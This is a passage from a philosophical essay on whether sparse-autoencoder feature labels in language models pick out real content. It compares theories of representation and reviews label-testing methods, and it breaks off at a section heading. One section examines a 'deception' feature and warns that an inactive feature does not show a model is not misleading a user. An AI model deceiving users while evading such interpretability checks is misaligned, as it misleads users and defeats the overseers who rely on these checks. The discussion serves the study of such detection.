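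A part of a model can have its own function even if training selects only for predicting the next token. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood, although natural selection favours whatever helps an animal to leave offspring. Concluding that every part's function is to predict the next token is closely related to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from the training objective that predicting tokens is all a model does.

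To test a teleological claim, a researcher would have to examine how the feature developed, for example by using copies of the model saved during training to check which texts produced the prediction errors that made the feature grow. Examining the finished network may not be enough, even in principle. If training produced one network and an accident produced another with identical weights, only the trained one would have contents on this theory. The labelling procedure described earlier does not use training history.

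The main difficulty is that selection cannot separate properties that always occurred together. If nearly every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, frogs that caught such things also caught flies, so their history doesn't determine which of the two the cells are for detecting. A second difficulty, specific to neural networks, is that training adjusts all the weights at once to improve the final output. A feature can therefore survive training even if it is active on the wrong texts, as long as other features cancel the effect. Training may never have given a separate function to a direction that an SAE later picks out.

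*Mechanistic Indicators* also mentions an easier test. Some philosophers hold that a concept has correct and incorrect uses as long as other people can assess them. Any labelled feature passes, since anyone can compare its activity with the label. But the standard of correctness then comes from the people who assess the feature, and the feature's content is only derived, like the meaning of a word on a page.

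### Structural correspondence

A street map represents a city because its lines are related to one another roughly as the streets are. On structural theories, internal states represent a domain in a similar way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a structural correspondence as a pairing of internal states with outside things in which a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the things. The relations needn't be of the same kind. In a rat's hippocampus, each place cell is most active in one location, and the cells for adjacent locations tend to excite each other, so excitation between cells corresponds to nearness between places. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network to find the shortest way to a goal while the animal isn't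 moving through those places.

Researchers have also found correspondences in language models. Williams cites a 2021 experiment in which Abdou and colleagues compared three early language models' activations for colour words with a standard system of colour coordinates. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. In a later experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark found that activity along certain dimensions followed the chronological order of historical events.

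Such findings don't establish content by themselves, because an interpreter who can choose the pairing can find a correspondence between almost any two structures. Putnam relied on this freedom when he mapped a rock's states onto an automaton. Most defenders of structural theories therefore add that the system has to use the correspondence. In the rat's case, its success in reaching its goal has to depend on how closely the cells match the layout of its surroundings.

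Williams also describes a subtler mistake. A set of internal states may correspond to one structure only because it corresponds to a second, similar structure, and the second may be what explains the system's success. For example, people write about crimson and scarlet in similar ways, so the pattern of colour words in text may partly mirror the colours themselves. If a model does well because it has captured the pattern of words, its match with the colours is a by-product.

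This matters for any model that has dealt only with text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns the statistics of the messages, and starts sending plausible replies. It has never encountered a coconut, only the signal for the word. Williams considers whether information about coconuts might still reach the octopus indirectly, since the word is correlated with them, but sees a serious obstacle because people so often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional.

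An experiment that Yetman describes comes closer to showing that a model exploits relations among colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole system, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, and the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it was 13%. A model that had only memorised pairs of codes and names could not have done so well after the rotation. However, the experiment tested only the model's answers, so it doesn't show which component produced them, and the model may have used relations among numbers and words rather than among colours.

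Structural theories also fit poorly with labels on single features. By itself, a feature has no structure beyond being more or less active. An arrangement of many features can mirror colours or places, but each feature then has content only through its position in the arrangement.

### Role in inference

Inferential-role theories, also called functional-role theories, define a state's content by what leads to the state and what the system then does with it. A state about the Golden Gate Bridge should follow from "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and lead to steps about suspension cables and the Pacific coast.

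Researchers can look for such a role by tracing how features affect one another. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, cites work of this kind from 2025 on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for capitals and for states are active first, then a feature for Texas, which makes the model more likely to answer "Austin". The label "Texas" fits what comes both before and after the feature, which is better evidence for the label than a list of passages that mention Texas.

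Inferential role may distinguish the labels "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the writer is discussing the Golden Gate Bridge", even though both apply to exactly the same texts. A state about the bridge should contribute to inferences about its length or colour, while a state about the writer should contribute to inferences about where the writer lives or what the writer wants to say. One feature might contribute to both kinds of inference, in which case the theory does not clearly determine which label is correct.

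It is hard to say which of a state's connections to other states determine its content. If they all do, the meaning of "Golden Gate Bridge" for a model changes slightly when it learns who painted the bridge last year. Holism is the view that a state's content depends on its relations to all or many other states, so no single feature has content alone. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists have no usable notion of similarity in meaning. Two words can be close together in one space of meanings and far apart in another, and there is no basis for deciding which space is right.

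Grindrod gives a reply that he and colleagues drew from the practice of language model researchers. Researchers treat two models as capturing a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. They can make this comparison even if the models' spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Grindrod also defends holism against an apparent challenge from SAE features, which suggest that "king" might get its meaning by combining features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, with no need for relations to other words.

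That dispute is about the meanings of words, but a similar one arises about whether the feature *royal* has content of its own or only through its relations to *masculine*, *leader* and other features. If the relations matter, the choice of autoencoder matters too. A larger autoencoder split Claude 3 Sonnet's "San Francisco" feature into eleven, so the original feature had different neighbours from any of the eleven. On a holist view, the original feature's label might be correct only relative to the smaller autoencoder.

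A whole can also represent something when its parts don't. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) gives the example of lattice gas models, which simulate a fluid on a two-dimensional grid with discrete time steps. The overall pattern resembles the flow of a real fluid, but someone who took the details of the grid for details of the fluid would draw false conclusions. Duede argued that scientists had no general warrant to read a network's units, layers and weights as representing individual aspects of the world. Researchers had not yet applied SAEs to production models, so evidence like the Golden Gate Bridge feature was missing. That evidence supports an exception for one well-studied feature, but it doesn't make the general warrant any less doubtful.

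### Conditions for language models

Harding (2023) drew on these theories to set three criteria for representation in language models, which Yetman quotes. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a given task, and the activations must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property.

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a system's internal state $R$ to represent $z$:

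1. $R$ carries information about $z$.
2. The system can exploit this information. Someone who navigates by a map exploits what it says about the streets, and someone who mops up milk with it doesn't.
3. By exploiting the information, the system becomes capable of robust behaviour related to $z$, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. $R$ plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

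The fourth condition excludes the printer's ink, since nobody who navigates by the map does anything related to ink.

Yetman leaves out Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible, arguing that whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. Both examples are convincing, but they don't count against Harding's criterion as Yetman quotes it. The criterion requires only that error be possible, and the second map meets it because everything but the highways is wrong.

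Without such a criterion, a feature may also meet the four conditions for several contents at once. A feature that helps a model write sensibly about the Golden Gate Bridge carries information about that bridge, about suspension bridges in general and about the words "Golden Gate", and it may support robust behaviour related to each. Yetman is explicitly neutral about *what* language models represent, including whether it is text or the wider world. The conditions are more useful for deciding whether a component represents anything than for choosing its label.

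In *Mechanistic Indicators*, Beckmann and Queloz say a model has conceptual understanding when it connects the many ways one thing can appear. They require a feature to be sensitive and specific to that thing, and also to play a causal role. The causal requirement answers a sceptic who grants the first two conditions but objects that any system that predicts its data efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. The sceptic argues that such a variable can correlate with the Golden Gate Bridge without being *about* it. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the steering experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet shows that the bridge feature has a causal role, and they conclude that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

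The answer works for causation, but the evidence on error is weaker. Beckmann and Queloz count the Golden Gate Bridge feature as specific because only the bridge produces its *strongest* activations, which leaves the weaker ones unexplained. They also suggest that the steered model's claim to be the bridge brings to mind the difference between correct and incorrect uses of a concept. But the experimenters had forced the feature far above its normal range, and Grindrod notes that doing this often breaks the model. A mistake produced by steering doesn't show which of the feature's ordinary activations are mistakes.

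Even if a feature meets every condition so far, it represents at most a concept. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability from propositional interpretability. On a standard view, propositions consist of concepts. For example, *the Golden Gate Bridge is large* contains *Golden Gate Bridge* and *large*. A propositional attitude is a relation to a whole proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 0.25. In a network, an attitude is occurrent if the current activations encode it, and dispositional if the weights store it until something activates it. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, in which a system would record all of an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time.

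He also allows for generalised attitudes that need no mind, to avoid a dispute about whether AI systems have minds. For example, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. Both states concern temperature, but one is a goal because of how the rest of the device responds to the gap between them. A researcher who studied either state alone could not tell whether it was the goal. Similarly, a researcher who studied only a feature labelled "loan refusal" could not tell whether the AI system registers such refusals as a fact or has them as a goal.

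### Why behaviour matters

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that to settle such questions, researchers must study what a model does across many situations as well as look inside it. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and act on it throughout the trial, without believing it. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. A probe that picks out the statements a model treats as true would pick out both those it believes and those it only accepts. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the stakes or the evidence and see what the model does.

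Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about concepts. A probe that seems to detect whether statements are true might instead detect whether experts widely believe them, because the two nearly coincide in most sets of test statements. They also report that probes in Othello give very different results depending on whether researchers classify the game by black and white squares or by whose turn it is.

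They use an example from neuroscience to show how studying behaviour can help. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field and alter it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists first studied this response by applying signals to the fish's whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

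For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. This is a good way to distinguish two contents when one applies without the other in some situation researchers haven't tried yet. It can't distinguish contents that always apply together, and it doesn't by itself identify the component responsible, so it has to be combined with work on the model's internals. Friedman and Duede accept that such work has a place. Williams and colleagues compatibly argue that a component's role becomes clear only through its effects on what the whole system does.

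### An invented feature

The theories differ most clearly on a feature that matches its label well but not perfectly. Suppose a researcher tests a feature labeled "Tower Bridge", after the drawbridge in London, on 100,000 passages. The feature and all its figures are invented for this example. It is active on 98% of passages that name the bridge, 40% of passages that describe it without naming it, and 5% of passages that mention only nearby landmarks, such as the Tower of London.

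| Kind of passage | Number | Active on | Silent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the bridge | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Describes it without the name | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Mentions only a nearby landmark | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Anything else | 94,800 | 0 | 94,800 |

The feature is active on 1,260 passages. Of these, 78% name the bridge, 84% name or describe it, and 100% concern either the bridge or a landmark near it. Only the last of these qualifies as the feature's content under Dretske's strict definition, so the 200 landmark passages are not errors. The 120 descriptions of the bridge on which the feature is inactive do not count against it either, because the definition concerns only what is true when a state is active.

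Mutual information gives a different ranking. The feature carries 0.071 bits about whether a passage concerns the bridge, 0.068 bits about whether it contains the name, and 0.056 bits about whether it concerns the bridge or a nearby landmark. A rule that chose the content with the most information would narrowly choose "Tower Bridge", and would count the 200 landmark passages as errors. But the candidates would also have to include the property of being one of the passages on which the feature is active. The feature carries 0.098 bits about that property, the most it can carry about anything, and makes no errors. The rule can keep "Tower Bridge" in first place only by excluding made-up properties of this kind, and the idea of information provides no reason to exclude them.

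On the teleological view, whether the feature's activity on the landmark passages is an error depends on whether that activity was useful in training. Texts about the Tower of London often go on to mention Tower Bridge. If slight activity on such texts improved the model's predictions, training favoured it, and it is correct. The feature's content would then be closer to "Tower Bridge is likely to come up" than to "Tower Bridge". If the activity did not improve the predictions, it is an error on all 200 passages. The descriptions on which the feature is inactive are failures if its function is to indicate the bridge. If training built the feature mainly to handle the name, they are not failures, and the 80 descriptions on which it *is* active need explaining.

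An inferential-role theorist would look at what the model does after the feature activates. If the 80 descriptions lead to the same later steps as the name does, about the Thames or about roads that lift to let ships through, that is evidence that the feature represents the bridge rather than its name. The researcher could also ask the model questions about the 120 descriptions that don't activate the feature. If the answers show that the model still identified the bridge, it must have used other components to do so, and the content belongs to a group of components that includes this feature, as holists would expect.

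On a structural theory, the figures do not yet show whether the component represents the bridge or its name. They rank names above descriptions and descriptions above landmarks. This order matches how closely a passage concerns the bridge, but it may match equally well how likely the word "Bridge" is to appear next. Under Harding's criteria, the content could depend on the task. It could be the name when the model completes a phrase and the bridge when the model answers a question about London.

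Another test that would help with several of these disputes is to give the model a passage about a pub called the Tower Bridge, far from London, and see what it writes when the feature is active. If it writes sensibly about beer and opening hours, the activity has caused no error, and the simplest interpretation is that the feature responds to the name. If it writes that the pub spans the Thames, and stops doing so when the researcher switches the feature off, the feature has led it to treat a pub as a bridge. The researcher then has a reason to call the activity a mistake that doesn't depend on the label.

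## The defence that labels are shorthand for predictions

A researcher who can't decide between the labels "Tower Bridge" and "the words 'Tower Bridge'" might reply that nothing important depends on the choice. On this view, someone who labels a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet "Golden Gate Bridge" is only abbreviating predictions. The feature will be active on new texts about the bridge, amplifying it will make the model bring up the bridge, and removing it will make the model do worse on questions whose answer is the bridge. The label is judged by whether these predictions come true, and nobody needs to add that the feature has the bridge as its content.

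Defending labels this way means keeping the activation and causal claims but giving up the content claim. It also means accepting the conclusion of the argument drawn from Block, that a mapping can fit a component perfectly without showing that the component has content of its own. Philosophers have defended related views about minds and computers, and they differ on how much of a label is up to the person who writes it.

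### Labels as glosses

Frances Egan holds, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, that the vehicles neuroscientists describe are real, but that their content is a gloss theorists add for their own purposes. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, which criticises this view, illustrates it with the fusiform gyrus, a brain region that responds to faces. Activity there varies to some degree with many things in a person's surroundings. On Egan's account, scientists pick "face" from among them because it best suits what they want to communicate.

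For an SAE feature, the theory would describe the direction, the inputs that activate it and its effects on later layers. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be the gloss. Egan could therefore accept that an interpreter chose the label for convenience and deny that this is a fault.

A gloss also sets a standard of correctness. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan notes that people often attribute content so they can assess a state's accuracy, but she holds that the state has accuracy conditions only relative to the gloss. On that view, the bridge feature's weak activity on other bridges is an error if the gloss is "Golden Gate Bridge" and correct if it is "famous bridges", and it makes no sense to ask which verdict is right apart from a gloss. Engineers who use the feature as a detector can still count false alarms, because they know what they want it to detect.

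Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of Egan's position "uneasy bedfellows". The combination looks easier to defend for SAE features than for brains, because training fixes a feature's direction before anyone writes a label. But the direction also depends on the choice of autoencoder, so the vehicle is not guaranteed to be real either.

*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* raises a more damaging objection. If talk of representations is only convenient labelling, theorists lose their main reason for positing representations. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when they try to explain why a model wrote about the bridge by saying that one of its features represents the bridge. If the label is shorthand, the explanation is only that a certain direction was active, and the word "bridge" indicates when to expect such activity.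 A defender can accept this, but the explanation is much more modest than the one most readers will take away.

### Representation as successful simulation

The philosopher Robert Cummins gives interpretation more work to do. In *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his 1989 book on mental representation, he starts with an adding machine. The machine deals in button presses and displays, which are physical, while addition relates numbers, which are not. Let $g$ be the function that takes a sequence of button presses to a display, and let $I$ be an interpretation that pairs presses and displays with numbers. The machine adds if

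$$g(x) = y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad +(I(x)) = I(y)$$

For example, pressing 2, +, 3 and = has to produce a display that $I$ pairs with five. Cummins holds that there is no "further fact" about whether the display represents five. If someone crossed the wires so that the display showed "7" whenever the sum was five, "7" would mean five *in the machine*, even though we read it as seven.

He makes the same point about names in computer programs. Suppose a program for the card game bridge contains a data structure that the programmer calls "K-clubs", meaning the king of clubs. If the program fails badly at the game, the data structure doesn't represent the king of clubs in the program, and the programmer should say only that she *meant* it to. Whether it represents the card depends on the processes that use the data structure as well as on the data structure itself. The same applies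 to an SAE feature called "Golden Gate Bridge". The name doesn't establish what the feature represents, so a researcher has to find out whether the computations that use the feature correspond to facts about the bridge.

Cummins would accept both readings of Block's logic gate. A system that simulates one function always simulates others, so contents are easy to come by, but he thinks this doesn't undermine explanations that rely on them. The disjunction problem doesn't worry him either. A feature can match "Golden Gate Bridge" imperfectly and "landmarks" better, and nobody has to choose between them permanently.

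But Cummins needs some limit on interpretation, or an adding machine would also be a multiplying machine. To read its displays as products, an interpreter would have to take "4" to mean 4 after "2 + 2" but 3 after "1 + 3". She could do this only by ignoring the display and doing the multiplication herself. Cummins therefore requires an interpretation to be "direct", so that the system, rather than the interpreter, does the computing. He admits that he can't define directness.

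The requirement matters for labels even without a definition. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to predict a feature's activity from the label "important words in context". The model may do well mostly through its own ability to identify which words are likely to matter, with little help from the label.

Cummins separates representation in this sense from the intentionality of thoughts. On his view, a calculator represents numbers without believing anything about them. A researcher who relies on his account to defend the label "deception" therefore can't use it to show that the model has beliefs or intentions.

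### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" offers a way to say that a label picks out something real without claiming that it picks out intrinsic content. Dennett held that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

The invented "Tower Bridge" feature illustrates this. It is active on 1,260 of 100,000 passages. Without a label, a researcher would need about 9,800 bits to tell a colleague which ones, even with the most efficient code. If both of them can tell which passages name or describe Tower Bridge, the researcher can say "Tower Bridge" and list the exceptions, which are 200 passages about other landmarks where the feature is active and 140 passages about the bridge where it is inactive. That takes about 2,700 bits. The label saves roughly 7,000 bits, far more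 than it takes to send two words.

This also deals with the made-up property that scored higher than every sensible label on mutual information, namely being one of the passages on which the feature is active. The colleague doesn't know which passages have that property, and telling her takes the full 9,800 bits, so the made-up label saves nothing.

Counting bits doesn't identify a single best label. A label that covers only passages containing the name leaves exceptions that take about 2,900 bits to encode, so it is nearly as good as "Tower Bridge". Dennett accepted this kind of result. He thought two observers could see different patterns in the same data, each with its own error rate, and that there might be no deeper fact about who was right.

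Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a short description can fail to explain, since a zip file compresses data without obviously helping anyone to understand it. They also require more of an explanation than good predictions of behaviour. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, and they distinguish explanations built from entities that exist in the network from rules of thumb that only help an interpreter to predict. Reading labels as shorthand for predictions can meet part of this requirement, because predictions about interventions concern what happens inside the network, but a label supported only by a record of activity doesn't meet it.

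### Wishful mnemonics

The worry that suggestive shorthand can mislead people in AI goes back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a programmer who calls his main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised the programmer to call the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did part of what understanding does.

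*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same paper, describes how he applied the test to a program's store of knowledge. The store represented the statement that happiness is a state of mind as a link from a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND, and neither node contained anything except its name. Renaming the second node "G1073" leaves only a link from HAPPINESS to G1073, which looks much less like knowledge.

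The defence is stronger for SAE features than for these nodes, since each feature has a direction and a record of activity before anyone names it. If we replaced the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name with its number, we would still have its responses to other languages and to photographs, and the results of steering. Someone who saw only the number and these results would probably suggest "Golden Gate Bridge" without help.

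Suppose a feature is labelled "deception" on the evidence of forty passages in which a character in a story lies to another. Someone who saw only the feature's number and the passages might suggest "lies in fiction", "dialogue between people who distrust each other" or "a secret about to come out". They would have no reason to suggest that the feature is active when the *model* deceives someone, so a researcher who draws that conclusion is drawing it from the label.

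The same test works on a chain of features, such as the one that leads from Dallas to "Austin". If the features were named G1, G2 and G3 instead of "capital", "state" and "Texas", a reader would learn only that G3 makes "Austin" more likely. To see the chain as a step of reasoning about geography, she needs to know what activates each feature and how changing it affects the model's output. If the researchers supply this, the English names save her time. Otherwise the chain makes sense only because English readers know that Austin is the capital of Texas.

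Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived McDermott's phrase and argued that such shorthand can influence experts without their noticing, even when they know it isn't literally true. She made the same complaint about the names of tests. Researchers had named one benchmark the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when machines outscored people on it, the press ran headlines that machines had overtaken humans at understanding language. But the benchmark covered only a limited version of the skill, and machines could often score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Feature labels can have the same problem. If a researcher labels a feature "honesty" because it predicts a model's score on a test called "honesty", the label is justified only as far as the test measures honesty.

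### The strong feature hypothesis

On this defence, a label is only shorthand for predictions about one feature, but researchers have often hoped for much more from a collection of labels. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, named the more ambitious view the "strong feature hypothesis" in a 2024 essay. On this view, everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand. A long enough catalogue of labelled features would then describe the model completely, and researchers could check whether the model was safe by reading the entries.

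Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but he doubted that they represent everything this way or that every direction has a simple meaning of its own. A network might contain features like the variable a programmer uses to count how many times a loop has run. The variable has a clear job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at those would struggle to name it.

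He also doubted that a feature has the same meaning everywhere. When he studied how small models match verbs to nouns, some features seemed to register whether a noun was singular or plural, but their strongest activations across a large body of text suggested something more specific. A label based on those activations would have missed what the features did in the sentences he studied.

His most far-reaching objection, taken from Dennett, is that a system can behave as if it had a rule or a goal without any part of it encoding one. The chess program AlphaZero may rank one move above another because it has searched many continuations. The ranking appears somewhere in the program, but there may be no place where an observer could read the reason for it.

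Smith later reviewed his own essay and decided that he had been too cautious, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks one objection was probably always enough to defeat the idea that each feature has a single meaning. If we say that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the little man in the head who would need another little man in his own. Smith concludes that researchers should use a component's function to work out what it represents, because its function gives it meaning. He also reports that the field has largely moved away from the strong hypothesis, and that people still find SAEs useful for exploring and debugging models.

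The shorthand defence survives most of this criticism. Predictions about the Golden Gate Bridge feature can be true even if other features have no simple meaning and much of the model's knowledge isn't in features at all. But the defence doesn't support conclusions drawn from a feature being inactive. A model whose "deception" feature is inactive may still be deceiving someone, unless all of its deception passes through that feature, which is close to what Smith denies.

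### What readers take from the word "deception"

"Deception" is a hard case for the defence because so many expectations come with the word.

| What a reader may expect | What a researcher would have to show |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on stories about liars | Activity on new stories with lies, and little on similar stories without them |
| The feature is active when the model misleads a user | Activity in conversations where other evidence shows that the model is misleading the user |
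| Removing the feature makes the model more honest | Fewer misleading answers after ablation, with the model's other abilities intact |
| An inactive feature means there is no deception | No deceptive answers while the feature is inactive, across many ways of producing them |
| The model is trying to make someone believe something false | Behaviour across varied situations that fits this aim better than it fits confusion or imitation |

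A research team might test the first row of the table thoroughly and leave the others untested. The defender has to say which predictions the label abbreviates. If it abbreviates only the ones the team tested, "deception" is a code name, and "lies in stories" would have been a better one. If it abbreviates everything in the table, most of the predictions are untested and nobody knows yet whether the label is good.

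The defender might say that scientists always use words to go beyond the cases they have checked, and that a label confined to past results would be useless. That is right, and it is the best reason to use a word instead of a number. But a label that covers unchecked cases is a hypothesis, and readers need to know how much of it researchers have tested.

The last row raises a further problem because, as Smith points out, any definition of strategic deception mentions mental states. The deceiver tries to make someone believe something the deceiver doesn't. Smith thinks it is quite hard to design experiments that show whether a model is in such a state. Cummins's account has a related gap. It works well for addition because mathematicians can define addition exactly without mentioning any machine, but Cummins doubted that people could specify most everyday abilities this way. Nobody has a comparable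 specification of deception to check a feature against. A detector for one defined kind of bad behaviour would be easier to build, and Smith allows that it may not require finding a representation of deception.

Labels can serve as shorthand for predictions only if researchers publish those predictions too. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a researcher would identify the model, layer and autoencoder, since the label may not apply to others. She would list the kinds of text she tested, the threshold for counting the feature as active, and how often it was active on text that wasn't about the bridge or inactive on text that was. She would also report how far she amplified the feature, what the model then did, whether she tried removing the feature, and which obvious inferences she had not tested.

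A defender of this view would also have to say how precise the predictions are meant to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at some chosen scale of precision, and they add that the interpreter must choose how to measure precision. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" may be precise enough for someone who wants to make a model talk about bridges, but a guarantee that a model will never mislead a user would require far more precise predictions from the label "deception".

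The entry could even cover mistakes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a test in which an experimenter copies activations from a text that has some property into the model's run on a text that lacks it. If the activations represent the property, the model should become more likely to treat the second text as having it. Someone who defends labels as shorthand can add this to the list of predictions without claiming anything about intrinsic content. For the bridge feature, the prediction would be that if the experimenter copies its activations into the model's run on a passage about a pub, the model will write about a bridge.

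## Tests of what labels predict about a feature's activity

Anyone who defends labels as shorthand for predictions needs to know how often those predictions are correct. The easiest prediction to check is where a feature will be active. A researcher runs the model on some text, records where the feature is active, and compares this record with where a reader would expect activity based on the label.

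Two things can go wrong. The label may cover texts on which the feature is silent, or the feature may be active on texts that the label doesn't cover. Researchers measure these errors with two fractions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{covered texts on which the feature is active}}{\text{all covered texts}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{covered texts on which the feature is active}}{\text{all texts on which the feature is active}}$$

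Both fractions measure how well the label predicts the feature's activity. In the terms used earlier, high recall means the feature is specific, and high precision means it is sensitive.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for labelling features, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has perfect recall but low precision, since people write "stop" in many other contexts. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with perfect precision but lower recall.

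Before computing either fraction, a tester has to decide which texts a label covers, and labels are often vague. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues remark that explanations often need to be explained themselves. They discuss the label "years between 2000 and 2003". English speakers disagree about whether "between" includes the end points, and it is unclear whether the label covers the phrase "the year before 2002".

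### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The oldest way to check a label is to read the texts that activate the feature most and look for something they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this check can be badly misleading. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Then they chose neurons in the last layer and read the ten sentences in each collection that activated each neuron most.

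On the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active when people asked what a song meant, including songs by Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as a Battle of Britain dogfight and talks about a football stadium. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a label that looked well supported.

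To find out how common this was, the team collected top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions in the activation space, along with 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two people looked for patterns in each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

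The sentences that most activated random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as those for real neurons, even though nothing in training had singled these directions out. So a clear pattern in a direction's top examples is weak evidence that the network uses that direction. Researchers have since studied this problem by scoring labels on untrained networks.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences about similar things lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that resemble each other, and they form a different group in each collection. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one finding an average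 of 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" also reports some real regularities. It tested whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity increased. In any single collection of text, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. In all four collections at once, 1.9% did, far more than chance would produce. Some of BERT's directions do track something general, but reading the ten sentences that activate a direction most is a poor way to identify it.

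The experiment used one summary vector for each sentence, whereas most feature labels concern activity on individual tokens. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion, because each promotes one next word and probably does so in any context. Its examples also came from the Pile, a large mixture of text from different sources, and each set of top examples included at least two of those sources. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur, even in a mixed collection, if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind of text.

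### Simulation scoring

OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 introduced what is now called a simulation score, which researchers can compare across thousands of features. Reading examples by eye gives no such number. GPT-4 first writes a label for a neuron. A language model then receives the label and some text, but not the neuron's real activity, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

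If $a_t$ is the real activity on token $t$, $s_t$ is the guess, and a bar marks an average over all the tokens, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

The simulation score is the correlation between a neuron's real activity and the activity guessed from its label. It is 1 when the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activity, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activity on five tokens is 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the guesses are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The guesses miss one of the two active tokens, but the correlation is still 0.97 because the strong activation affects it much more than the weak one. A high simulation score is therefore mostly evidence about a neuron's strongest activity.

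OpenAI scored the labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 this way and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised the label using the neuron's activity on them. *Automated Interpretability*, a course page from Bau Lab, a university research group, notes that scores fell for neurons in deeper layers but were more encouraging on samples that combined a neuron's top texts with random ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method also worked less well on larger models.

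Scores may be low because GPT-4 wrote bad labels or because most neurons can't be described briefly. The second reason probably explains a large share of the low scores, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI, these labels capture most of what a neuron does when it is highly active.

### A stricter test of the best labels

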